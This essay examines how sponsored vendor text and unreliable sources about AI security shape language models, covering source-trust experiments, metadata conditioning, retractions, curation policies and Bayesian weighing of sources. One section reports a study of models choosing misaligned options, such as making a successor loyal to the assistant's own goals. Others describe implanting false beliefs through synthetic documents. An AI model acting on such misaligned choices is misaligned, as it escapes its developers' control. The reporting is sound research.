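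How a text is written also affects how readily models learn from it. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on conflicting documents learned faster from formal text and from text with fewer spelling mistakes, and that larger models showed this preference more clearly. The paper attributes the preference to models giving more weight to features of documents that usually agreed with the majority. Changing how often documents with a given feature agreed with the rest could create or erase a preference for that feature. A vendor's white paper is formal and proofread, and if other sites also repeat its figures, models may come to treat its style as a mark of reliability.

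### An experiment with random tags

The most direct evidence that models can learn to favour a source comes from Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and six questions and answers about each of 4,000 famous people. They replaced the people's names with meaningless aliases and wrote short "definitions" that linked each alias to a name. Each definition also contained a random six-character tag that stood for a source. In "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", for example, the source "qwerty" states that xyz is Cleopatra.

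The researchers then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a small dataset, in two stages. The first stage mixed definitions with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always fitted the answers, so if the definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, the answers said that xyz was a queen. Definitions with the other tag never fitted, so an alias might be defined as "Socrates" while the answers said that this person had lived in the UK. The model could improve its answers by using definitions with the first tag and ignoring those with the second.

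The second stage contained only definitions, all for new aliases. Every definition was accurate, whichever tag it had, and nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the tag that was reliable in the first stage. It had learned to absorb more from definitions with that tag. The paper calls this implicit meta-learning because the model learns how to learn without anyone designing the training for that purpose.

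During training, the model predicted the text of both kinds of definition about equally well. The difference appeared only when it had to use the definitions to answer other questions. A model might likewise complete a vendor's slogan word for word but give it little weight in an answer, so the ability to recite a claim is poor evidence that a model treats it as true.

The team describes the differences as "small but significant", and they held on average across 20 runs with different random tags. The effect first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and grew with size. That may be because larger models have learned more facts, such as where Socrates lived, and can therefore detect when a definition conflicts with them.

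The second stage also included definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen. When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias referred to, it did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable one. They couldn't explain this, and when they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag. Still, in the two-stage version the model seems to have learned to discount a bad source more than to trust a good one. That would be little help against a newly created site such as the Kalamazoo Beacon, which has no bad record.

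In another version, definitions with the reliable tag were true 95% of the time and those with the unreliable tag were false 95% of the time. The model absorbed the reliable source's few false definitions more than the unreliable source's few true ones, even though answers in its training data contradicted the false ones. A vendor who buys an article on a trade site with good reporters would benefit from this effect.

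These experiments all used toy data, and the effect mostly disappeared unless the person's name came at the end of the definition. Ordinary web pages have no tag once a developer has stripped out their addresses, so the model would have to recognise the source from its style or from names in the text. A vendor's record would also be much less clear-cut than that of a tag that is always right or always wrong.

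### Do models remember where a claim came from?

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tried to determine, from the model's internal activity as it answered questions about an alias, which tag the alias's definition had carried. They couldn't do this for definitions that began with the tag, so the model was probably not retrieving the source when it answered. It seems instead to have learned less from the unreliable source during training, and a model that learned this way may be unable to identify the sources of its claims.

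Commercial models are bad at naming the source of a research paper from memory. In *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?*, Thelwall gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asked it, without a web search, to guess the journal, the year and the first author's institution. It named the right journal for 2.7% of uncited articles and 32.6% of the most highly cited ones. ChatGPT 4.1, a stronger model, named the right journal for only a small majority of the highly cited articles.

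Some of the correct answers may have been lucky. ChatGPT 4o-mini correctly named the journal for 18.4% of articles from Nature Communications, but it also often suggested that journal for articles from elsewhere. It did worse on institutions, where one of its most common answers was "University of XYZ". It was correct for 13.6% of the highly cited articles, even though Thelwall accepted a match with any author's institution.

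Papers in predatory journals tend to attract few citations, so they probably resemble the 2.7% group. A model that had learned a claim from one of them without the journal's name couldn't use the journal's reputation to discount it. For vendor research, the authors' affiliations matter too. In the 80% ransomware paper, they were the only sign that a vendor had taken part. Newer models may retain more of these details than these models did, and those that search the web can look them up.

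### Training with the address attached

A developer can restore information about a document's source by putting a label, such as the page's web address, in front of the text, which is called metadata conditioning. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) showed why this might help by training models on biographies of invented people. One-eighth of the text was "useful" and repeated the facts about each person 100 times. The rest was "junk" drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom never appeared. The junk reduced the amount that models stored about the useful people by a factor of up to 20. When every useful biography began with the same special marker, the reduction was only a factor of 2, although nobody had told the models what the marker meant.

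Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that if training text is marked with its domain name, such as wikipedia.org, models would discover by themselves which sites are rich in knowledge. But the junk data in their experiments was junk only because it was rarely repeated, not because it was false or paid for. When the junk instead described the same 1,000 people repeatedly, it did no harm. By this standard, a claim that fifty sites copied from one press release counts as useful, and a model could learn to give more weight to vendors whose claims other sites repeat.

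Real addresses make training more efficient. Gao and colleagues put the domain name in front of each page for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. Their model trained on 160 billion tokens (fragments of text) and matched one trained on 240 billion, so it needed a third fewer. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) found a larger reduction with full web addresses, where a model needed 60 billion tokens to reach the average test score that an ordinary model reached after 100 billion.

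These savings may come simply from sorting the text into groups, and they aren't evidence that models learn to trust Wikipedia more than a content farm. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average score stayed at 56.7%, so the model only needed to know which pages belonged together. This result alone doesn't rule out trust, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues used random strings too. But the model still scored 56.6% with labels that gave only a page's topic, which doesn't indicate whether the source is reliable.

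The tests were also poorly suited to measuring trust, because they mostly covered school knowledge and common sense. The closest to a test of trust was TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions, and the score on it rose from 35.2% to 38.5%. An ordinary model trained on 50% more data scored 37.8%, so most of that gain may reflect better training in general.

Researchers have also tried labeling training documents by quality. The first Fan study used whole-number scores for educational value and found no benefit. In *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), scores with finer steps saved as much data as web addresses did, but using both labels together gave no lasting advantage. The researchers concluded that a label has to be detailed to help. Such scores may not teach a model which sources to trust, however, because a good advertorial could also get a high score for educational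 value.

A model can also respond to the name of a source that doesn't exist. Gao and colleagues made up web addresses to suit each test, such as factquizmaster.com, and put them before the questions. The average score of the model trained with domain names rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. Since the addresses were invented, the model must have been responding to how they looked, much as the models in the previous tests favoured invented newspapers.

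Metadata conditioning can do harm when the user's prompt is short. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on artificial languages with 32 possible combinations of grammar rules. For one model, half of the training sentences came with labels that gave the full combination. Another model never saw labels. Both then had to complete sentences without any labels:

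| Length of the prompt | Correct sentences, trained without labels | Correct sentences, trained with full labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 symbols | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 symbols | 83.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 symbols | 81.6% | 83.0% |

The model trained with labels had become worse at inferring the kind of text it was reading from a few symbols. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi found a milder version of this on real web text. Their model did better than the ordinary one when the prompt included five worked examples (47.8% against 46.7%) but not when it contained only the question (46.9% against 46.7%). They also failed to reproduce the gain Gao and colleagues reported. People usually ask a chatbot about AI risk in a sentence or two, without examples, so they might see little of the benefit, although later training as an assistant could change this.

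At least one company, China's StepFun, uses the technique in a large model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model with 196 billion parameters, trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. Each training document started with a label that gave its content type (such as book, paper or web page), language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model had to predict the label as well as the text. After that, the labels stayed but no longer counted towards the loss. StepFun justifies this on grounds of efficiency and reports no test of whether the model gives more weight to better sources. A "paper" label would presumably apply to papers from predatory journals as well as good ones, although the source field might separate them.

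### Claims that are true and claims that sound true

A model that knows nothing about a source could still reject a claim based on its content. To do so, it must distinguish what is true from what merely sounds familiar. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that this ability doesn't improve steadily during pretraining.

Researchers tested copies of OLMo 3, an open model, saved at many points during pretraining. The prompt first showed the model obvious claims labelled true or false, such as the claim that the Renaissance began in Japan (false). The model then had to judge claims where first impressions mislead, such as common misconceptions or the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that had only learned what sounds true would get these wrong. Performance jumped up and down from one saved copy to another instead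 of climbing steadily.

These jumps can be extreme. In a related test, the earlier answers in the prompt ran 1, 2, 3, and the model had to work out a sum instead of continuing the pattern with 4. The 32-billion-parameter version got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its loss and its scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable throughout, so a developer who watched only those would have missed the drop. Wen and colleagues think that shallow and deeper ways of solving a task compete for limited capacity in the model, and that the most recent training data may determine which one it uses. Larger models did better but had the same problem on harder tasks.

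All of these copies predate the model's training as an assistant, and none of the claims was about AI. But vendors' claims tend to sound true, because their authors write them to persuade. In 2025, the claim that "AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks" fitted what many people already expected. A model relying on plausibility would be likely to miss the duller truth that nobody has measured the share.

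### What text about AI does to a model

Pretraining text about AI can also affect how a model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text from DCLM and varied only the material about AI. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. They counted how often the models picked the "misaligned" option, the one that people responsible for the system wouldn't want.

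For some of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of added documents written by other AI models, in forms such as news articles, research papers and science fiction. These documents described AI systems in situations like those in 2,671 of the test questions. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
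|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories of well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to questions they didn't cover, while the stories of misaligned AI made a difference only on the matched questions. After the same assistant training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the well-behaved examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on the bad examples did slightly better than the ordinary one, so more text about misbehaving AI doesn't always make the finished assistant worse.

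Vendors' articles about agents that leak data or ignore their instructions are part of the web's text about AI, so they might contribute to such effects. Any contribution is probably small, because the added documents amounted to about 5 billion tokens in the main stage of training and were aimed at the test questions. The filter that produced the second row flagged 9.3% of the documents, including general discussion of AI and stories with hostile machines such as HAL 9000, so the result doesn't show which kind of text was responsible. The test also measured what a model does when it plays an AI assistant, and the results may not apply to what it tells users about the risks of AI.

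Tice and colleagues sorted text by how the AI in it behaved, not by who wrote or paid for it. Nobody seems to have published a study that trains two otherwise identical models, one on paid text about AI risk and one on independent text, and compares their outputs. Such a study would have to match the topics as well as the amount of text. Otherwise, a difference between the models could come from the subjects vendors choose to cover rather than from payment.

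## Should training data curators remove, label or keep this material?

Curators, the people who choose a model's training text, must decide what to do with the advertorial on Information Security Buzz before anyone has compared models trained with and without such pages. They can delete it, show it to the model less often, add a note about who paid for it, or keep it as it is. The right choice depends mostly on how models learn.

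### The case for each policy

The best argument for removal is that a false claim is hard to undo once a model has learned it. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements about capital cities, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, and then continued training on text that left those countries out. The false answers didn't fade, and in one set of runs the number of answers that began with the false capital rose from 121 of 165 to 146. Wu and Bao list removing sponsored content from a trained model as an open problem.

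Commercial text also seems to be poor training material. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained small models on one kind of web text each, and the model trained only on advertisements and commercial sites was among the weaker ones. But they didn't test whether removing commercial text improves an ordinary mixture, and the model trained on the full mixture beat every model trained on one kind of text. Affiliate sites publish reviews, which belong to the opinion category, and that category produced the fourth-best model.

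Removing a paper works only if its claim is removed too. Deleting the paper behind the 80% ransomware figure would leave TechRadar's story about it, and deleting every page with the figure might still leave the impression it created. Tian and Rizoiu tested a similar case, using Facebook posts that claimed more than 180 arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. When the training passages gave the correct number but kept the words "arrests for arson", 58% of the models' answers still said there had been arrests for arson. None did when the passages had the correct wording and the inflated number. Filtering for "80%" would similarly miss an article saying that AI drives most ransomware.

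A curator who can't tell which vendor pages are wrong can sample all of them less often. This assumes that how often a claim appears in the training data affects what a model learns. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a large Llama model on invented documents supporting a false claim. The model typically began to answer as if the claim were true after somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. In the invented collection where vendors wrote 80 of 100 passages about ransomware, a model that ignored sources gave "80%" a probability of 74%. Showing it only a quarter of the vendors' passages would cut that to 50%, and the vendors' accurate reports of software flaws would stay in the data. Lower sampling is less useful in a data void, where, for example, only one company has written about an attack. Its pages are then the only text on the subject at any sampling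 rate, though the model may see them too rarely to learn much.

Labelling relies on a model using the label to decide how much to trust the text. Labels do work when a model reads them along with the question. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) showed five models the original and officially corrected versions of 59 passages and asked which version applied. Most of the corrections were minor-looking fixes to EU law that changed its meaning. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time. When both versions were dated and the corrected one was marked as a correction, the four larger models chose it 99–100% of the time.

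Slocum and colleagues tested labels in training by putting a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This barely weakened the model's belief in plausible claims, even when a longer notice spelled out which parts were untrue. The notices helped only with blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The model could easily tell that the documents were untrustworthy when asked directly. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none also made no difference.

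Yet models did learn to discount an unreliable source in the experiments with random tags, perhaps because other training text contradicted its claims. The documents that Slocum and colleagues wrote all agreed with each other, and heeding the notice had little benefit in training. The effect of a "sponsored" label on AI security pages would probably fall between these two results, because other text contradicts some of the vendors' claims and confirms many others. The stronger reason to label pages is that a developer can delete them from the next training run if they turn out to do harm, but can't easily recover pages it threw away.

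The case for keeping the text unlabelled comes from research on toxic language. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models trained on more toxic text got better at recognising it. They produced more toxic output at first, but later training corrected them more easily. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of advertorials might recognise one in web search results. That assumes it can learn to distinguish persuasion from information without labels. Toxic text is recognisable by its wording, but writers of advertorials try to make them look like journalism. Too much toxic text also seemed to make the models harder to correct, and nobody knows how much advertising would be too much. A model would probably learn to recognise advertorials faster if they were labelled, so the main advantage of leaving them unlabelled is that it takes no work.

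### How well can curators find it?

Ordinary banner adverts aren't much of a problem. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that ads from automated ad networks don't appear in the text that crawlers extract. Readers' comments often do, so a label based on a page's publisher may not describe everything on the page.

To identify predatory journals, curators can start from lists that people maintain. Jeffrey Beall built his blacklist by looking for signs such as promises of rapid review, papers outside the journal's stated field and high fees without proper editorial work, according to *An open automation system for predatory journal detection*. Volunteers at the Directory of Open Access Journals, which lists journals that meet its standards, have flagged thousands of suspicious ones since 2003. But the owners of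 a flagged journal can open a new one under another name, a problem that computer scientist Daniel Acuña compares to whack-a-mole in University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025).

People also misjudge whether journals are predatory. *Faculty knowledge and attitudes regarding predatory open access journals* reports a test in which 172 academics each looked at the website of a real predatory journal in a field they knew. Sixty per cent identified it as predatory, 15% thought it was legitimate and 25% weren't sure.

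Zhuang, Liang and Acuna (2025), in *Estimating the predictability of questionable open-access journals*, trained a program to identify questionable journals, using 12,869 journals listed in the Directory of Open Access Journals and 2,536 that the directory had removed for questionable practices. The program analyzes a journal's website, including its design and grammar, and whether its editorial board has established researchers. It also uses publication data, since questionable journals tended to publish unusually many articles by authors who had many affiliations and often cited themselves.

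The team then ran it on 15,191 open-access journals and had experts review a subset of those it flagged. Physics World gives the resulting estimates:

| | Questionable | Probably legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,092 | 345 |
| Not flagged | about 1,780 | about 11,970 |

About 24% of the flagged journals were therefore false alarms, and the program caught only 38% of the questionable ones. The French library school Enssib notes that users can make it more cautious, but then it misses even more questionable journals. Acuña recommends it for a first pass, with people making the final decision.

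Some of the warning signs may also become less useful or count against legitimate researchers. Clumsy websites used to expose fake journals, but *Journal indexation and predatory publishing* warns that generative AI now produces polished sites with convincing policy documents. The program also treats a low h-index combined with heavy self-citation as a warning sign. The h-index measures how much an author has published and how often that work is cited, so many early-career researchers have a low one.

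Advertising has no equivalent of the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ). Curators could list newswires and vendors' blogs by hand, but that wouldn't work for trade sites, which mix paid and independent articles. Software can also score whole sites. In *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources*, Burdisso, Sánchez-Cortés and colleagues (2024) started with some sites whose reliability ratings were known and used the links between sites to estimate the reliability of others. The scores correlated well with journalists' ratings (0.80), and software can update them far more cheaply than people can. But a vendor's paid article would get the same score as the trade site that ran it.

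To judge individual pages, a curator could search their original code for disclosures, much as GetCited did, but this would miss unlabelled placements. A text classifier, like the one Myntti and colleagues used to sort their pages, can catch open sales pitches, but it would probably file an advertorial called "What is prompt injection?" under descriptions or instructions, the two categories that produced the best models when used as training data.

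### What a filter takes out

Even a much better detector would remove a lot of independent work. Suppose that a collection has 100,000 pages about AI security and that someone paid for 10% of them. A filter catches 90% of the paid pages and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It removes 9,000 paid pages and 4,500 independent ones, so a third of what it removes is independent. In general,

independent share of removals = f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + cp)

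where p is the share of pages that are paid, c is the share of paid pages the filter catches, and f is the share of independent pages it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on p, which nobody has measured for AI security:

| Paid share | Filter | Paid pages removed | Independent pages removed | Independent share of removals | Paid share of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33% | 1.2% |
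| 2% | Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 73% | 0.2% |
| 10% | Catches 38%, wrongly flags 2.8% | 3,800 | 2,520 | 40% | 6.6% |

The last row uses the journal detector's approximate error rates. If a curator sampled the pages flagged by the first row's filter at a quarter of the normal rate instead of deleting them, paid pages would make up 3.6% of the text the model trained on. This is worse than the 1.2% after deletion, but the model would still train on some of the 4,500 independent pages.

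The filter's mistakes won't be a random 5% of pages, because it will tend to flag pages that resemble advertising. These might include a clear guide to securing AI agents or a company's honest account of a flaw in its own product. An independent page about a rare topic is also much harder to replace than one of many explanations of phishing.

### Venue, funding or the claim itself

A curator could avoid judging individual pages by admitting only certain venues. For AI risk, this would leave out a lot of material, because much of the field's work appears first outside journals. The technique that Slocum and colleagues tested first appeared on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in April 2025, and their own study appeared as a preprint. Requiring peer review would have kept both out of the training data for any model trained in the meantime.

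Approved lists of journals have gaps too. *Discoverability of African Journals by Google Scholar and Inclusion in Scopus* found that the Directory of Open Access Journals listed only 9.32% of 418 open-access African journals. Some of the others may be bad, but their absence from the list isn't evidence of that. A curator who kept only listed journals could exclude a student's paper on testing a chatbot's safeguards in Yoruba because the journal that published it never applied to be listed.

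Rules could instead be based on who funded the work or whether others can check the claim. Gracia's study is a useful test because it would do badly under most simple rules. It is a preprint, its author co-founded a company that sells related tools, an AI model did nearly all the reading, and six of its quality checks failed. But Gracia disclosed all of this and published the data and scripts. The journal detector also has a commercial connection, since Acuña founded a company that makes research-integrity tools, according to The Scientist's *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*.

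| Document | Keep only peer-reviewed work | Flag authors who sell a related product | Keep claims that others can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 80% ransomware paper | Removes it | Flags it | Removes it, since the paper doesn't show that any attack used AI |
| The journal detector | Keeps it | Flags it | Keeps it |
| Gracia's study | Removes it | Flags it | Keeps it |
| The study by Slocum and colleagues | Removes the preprint | Flags it if AI developers count | Keeps it |
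| A fake paper in a predatory journal | Keeps it, unless someone has listed the journal | Misses it | Removes it, since its references don't exist |

The funding rule makes sense as a label but not as a reason to delete, because it flags good and bad work alike. The claim rule gives the best results, but somebody has to apply it to millions of pages. AI models might do that, though at least some have reported errors far too readily. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models whether published papers had clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 flagged at least 97% of the papers it assessed in each of eight journals. Current models may be more accurate, but a curator would need to test them on papers that specialists had already checked.

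A more modest labelling scheme would record what kind of evidence a page offers. Curators would label AvePoint's 88.4% figure "survey", the 80% ransomware figure "inferred from gangs' reputations", and the OpenClaw flaw "reproducible demonstration". These labels require less judgement than "true" or "reliable", and they would be useful even when a page's author has no commercial interest.

### Retractions and withdrawn reports

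Corrections often fail to reach training data. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used for training, holds about 12,200 papers that journals had retracted, roughly a third of those the study searched for. For 79% of the retracted papers in a sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

Coverage of a retraction elsewhere in the training data doesn't seem to help models much in identifying the retracted paper. Thelwall gave three open models, without web search, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had received unusual public attention, and asked whether each had been retracted. The models answered no for 82% to 88% of the papers. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason. The models were probably trained on news about some of these retractions but didn't connect it with the papers.

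Curators could fix much of this before each training run. Crossref, which registers DOIs for scholarly papers, distributes the Retraction Watch database in machine-readable form. A program can match it against the collection by DOI, or by title and year where the DOI is missing. Gracia's matching by title and year was right in 145 of 150 cases. The right response depends on why the paper was retracted. If someone fabricated the data, the curator should delete the paper but keep the retraction notice and any reporting about it, since a warning attached to the paper might not work. If the journal published a corrected version, the curator should replace the old version with it. If the paper was plagiarised, its content may still be accurate, and the curator can keep the original.

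Nothing like the Retraction Watch database exists for withdrawn company reports and working papers. MIT Sloan deleted its ransomware paper, but older web crawls may still contain it. Curators could compare crawls to find widely copied reports that have disappeared or gained an editor's note. A person could then check whether each report was withdrawn, since pages also often disappear when companies redesign their websites. Once curators know that a report was withdrawn, they can search for its distinctive figures, such as the ransomware paper's 80.83%, and mark the pages that repeat them.

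No AI developer seems to have said publicly that it checks training data for retractions. The closest example is from search, where Consensus said it had started using retraction data in its research tool, according to an MIT Technology Review article excerpted by beSpacific. The tool had earlier cited 18 of 21 retracted papers without mentioning the retractions, and in a later test it cited five. Developers could use the same retraction data to check training data.

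Cleaning the data is enough only if the developer trains the next model from scratch. If the developer continues from an older model, that model may still hold the old claims, and training it on the truth may not fully undo them. Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and retrained them on the correct ones. The models then preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But when a simple program used their yes-or-no answers as clues to pick a capital from eight cities, it picked correctly only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance. A model that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same retraining.

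This result came from three runs in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the false statements appeared beside the true ones, as they usually would on the web, accuracy after correction was much higher, at 82.7%. A developer should still check how a corrected model uses a fact, for instance by asking it to plan a security budget as well as to state how many attacks use AI.

### What to record, and who decides

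Whatever policy a curator chooses, it can change course later only if it kept the relevant information. For each document, that means:

- the web address, publisher, collection date and any DOI
- any sponsorship disclosure, copied word for word from the original page, or "none found" (which doesn't mean independent)
- the authors' employers and declared conflicts of interest
- the original source of copied text or statistics, if known
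- the date of and reason for any retraction or withdrawal
- whether the curator removed, down-weighted or labelled the document, and under which rule

The curator should also publish its rules, the lists it relied on, and how often people disagreed with the filter on a random sample. Separate error rates for different regions, languages and kinds of publisher would show whether the filter made more mistakes on work from independent researchers or African journals. The EU's required summary has no field for payment, so developers would have to disclose most of this voluntarily.

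One objection is that this gives curators too much say over what models learn about AI risk. The objection is serious because the biggest curators are AI developers, who have their own interests in the subject. A developer could call its critics' posts low-quality and delete them, and outsiders who can't see the data wouldn't know. In a public dataset, a developer could hide the same bias even better by giving those posts lower sampling weights, since they would still turn up in a search.

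Labels are easier to defend when they record facts that others can verify, such as a disclosure on the page that Acme Security paid for it, than when they record opinions such as "unreliable", which may be politically skewed if a model assigned them. The curator still has to choose which facts to record. A developer that labelled content funded by security vendors but not content it funded itself would give a misleading picture.

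Leaving everything unmarked doesn't avoid the problem either. DCLM's curators already discarded about nine in ten pages for not resembling the text they preferred. Among the pages that remain, whoever publishes the most has the most influence, and on AI security that may well be the vendors.

Publishing the filtering rules lets outsiders challenge them, but it also helps sellers get around them. A trade site that knew the filter looked for the word "sponsored" could switch to "partner insight". A curator could publish its criteria and error rates but show the exact word lists and cut-offs only to independent auditors.

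## How should a model weigh sources when it answers?

A chatbot that searches the web will find vendors' pages even if its developer filtered the training data carefully. It may retrieve a company's study, a news story about the study and a critic's blog post, and its answer depends on how much weight it gives each one. Bayes' rule is the standard way to weigh evidence in probability theory, and although chatbots don't work through it step by step, it is a useful ideal to compare them with.

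### What one source is worth

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(source makes the claim, if it is true) / P(source makes the claim, if it is false)

Suppose the invented claim that most companies using AI agents lost customer data through an agent last year starts with a probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A security company then publishes a study that supports the claim. If such a study is three times as likely to appear when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. The study nearly triples the probability, but the claim is still probably false.

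If a search returns four articles that all repeat this one study, a model that counts them as independent multiplies the odds by three for each one, which gives odds of 81 to 19, or 81%. The articles contain no evidence beyond the study, so the model wrongly treats an unlikely claim as likely. The five web pages behind one bought CV gave the same false impression of independent evidence.

The likelihood ratio depends on what the source would have published if the claim were false, so even a respectable source can have a ratio of 1. MIT's ransomware paper counted every attack by the gangs it had selected, so it would have reported 80.83% whether AI had driven all of those attacks or none. Its figure should therefore barely change the odds. A statement against the speaker's interest usually has a high ratio. Proofpoint's strategy chief had little commercial reason to say that AI hadn't fundamentally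 changed ransomware, so he probably believed it.

### When sources are partly independent

Four articles are rarely worth exactly one source or exactly four. A good reporter might ask the vendor for its questionnaire or call an outside expert. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives a formula for reports whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two reports, then k reports are worth

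k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For the four articles, if all of them agree and each would triple the odds on its own, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Independent sources they are worth | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 14% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes the claim more likely false than true. Nobody can measure that correlation for a handful of news stories, so a model can't use the formula precisely, but it can recognise that stories quoting the same percentage from the same company belong near the bottom of the table.

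A common remedy is to keep one text per source, or to tell the model to count each source once. According to the paper, this throws away some evidence when the separate reports are noisy, and a model given the instruction may discount too much or too little. With vendor statistics the loss is probably small, because most articles copy the number without checking it.

Models may already do some of this discounting. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found signs that most of the models it tested respond to at least some forms of dependence between sources. That is more encouraging than the experiment in which a social media account could gain weight relative to a government agency just by appearing twice. But the paper also found that models more readily adopt an outside error when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible, and many people found the "80% of ransomware"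 claim plausible in 2025. Naming a source also changed how much weight models gave a message, even when nothing in the conversation confirmed the attribution. A page that attributes its number to MIT could therefore gain weight whether or not MIT published it.

The same reasoning applies to asking several chatbots. If three of them share a search index or were trained on the same web pages, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources.

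### Tracing a claim to its origin

Before weighing its sources, a system has to find out how many origins its pages have. For a statistic, it can start by comparing the figures. Two separate surveys are unlikely to both produce a number like 88.4%, so pages that share it almost certainly share a source. The system can then follow each page's link or attribution back until it reaches a page that describes collecting the data. Dates help when the links are missing, since a copy can't be older than its original.

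Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts. Scholars use them to work out which medieval manuscript a scribe copied from. SecureWorld's article repeated the ransomware paper's wrong figure for ALPHV. An independent count would be very unlikely to produce the same error.

Who owns the pages also matters. Two articles with different wording and no link between them may still come from one company, as with the 37 websites that promoted congressional candidates or the journals that turned out to share an office address. Registration dates and company records can reveal common ownership, but a chatbot would have to look beyond its first search results to find them.

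Often a model won't be able to trace a claim to the original study, for example because a writer rounded 80.83% to "four in five" or because the original PDF disappeared, as MIT's did. The model should then treat all the copies as one source of unknown quality and tell the user that it couldn't find the study. If it cites five copies instead, its answer will look better supported than one that cites only the original.

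### Why domain authority is a poor shortcut

A model can judge a page by its domain without the several searches that tracing a claim can take. Domain authority is the standing of a whole website, which search companies and marketers usually estimate from the links pointing to it. In the ransomware case, relying on domain authority would have favored the weak claim, which was on a university's site, over the correction, which was on a researcher's personal blog.

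Suppose a system starts with odds of 1 to 19 that the 80% figure is correct, multiplies them by 10 because the claim appears on a university site, and divides them by 1.5 because a personal blog disputes it. It would give the figure a probability of about 26%. A system that read the paper's method would multiply by 1 instead of 10 and, with the same weight for the blog, end at about 3%. All of these ratios are invented, but the error doesn't depend on their exact size.

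An MIT domain shows that someone at MIT published the page, but not whether anyone checked its calculations. Trade sites publish paid articles and reporting under the same domain. The number of links to a site measures how well known it is, and a site can become well known by publishing alarming numbers.

A page's domain is some evidence of its accuracy. A random page from a university's site is probably more accurate than one from a site that churns out articles to attract search traffic, and when a page doesn't explain its method, there may be little else to go on. It makes sense for the system to start with a guess based on the domain and drop it once it has read the study.

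### What developers say they do

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude to use good judgement about documents and search results. Claude may reasonably trust an established programming tool unless clear evidence shows it is faulty, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". The passage leaves Claude to judge which websites those are.

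*How we built our multi-agent research system*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, describes AI agents that search the web and write reports. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic says human testers noticed that early versions consistently chose content farms, sites that mass-produce pages to rank well in searches, over better sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Anthropic added advice on source quality to the agents' instructions, which it says "helped resolve this issue".

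That testimony is useful because it isn't flattering to the product and because it counts personal blogs among the authoritative sources, which a rule based on domain authority would not. But the passage doesn't give the share of content farms before or after the change. An Anthropic help page tells users that the quality of Claude's answers depends on its sources and that they should review the pages it cites, which leaves part of the evaluation to them.

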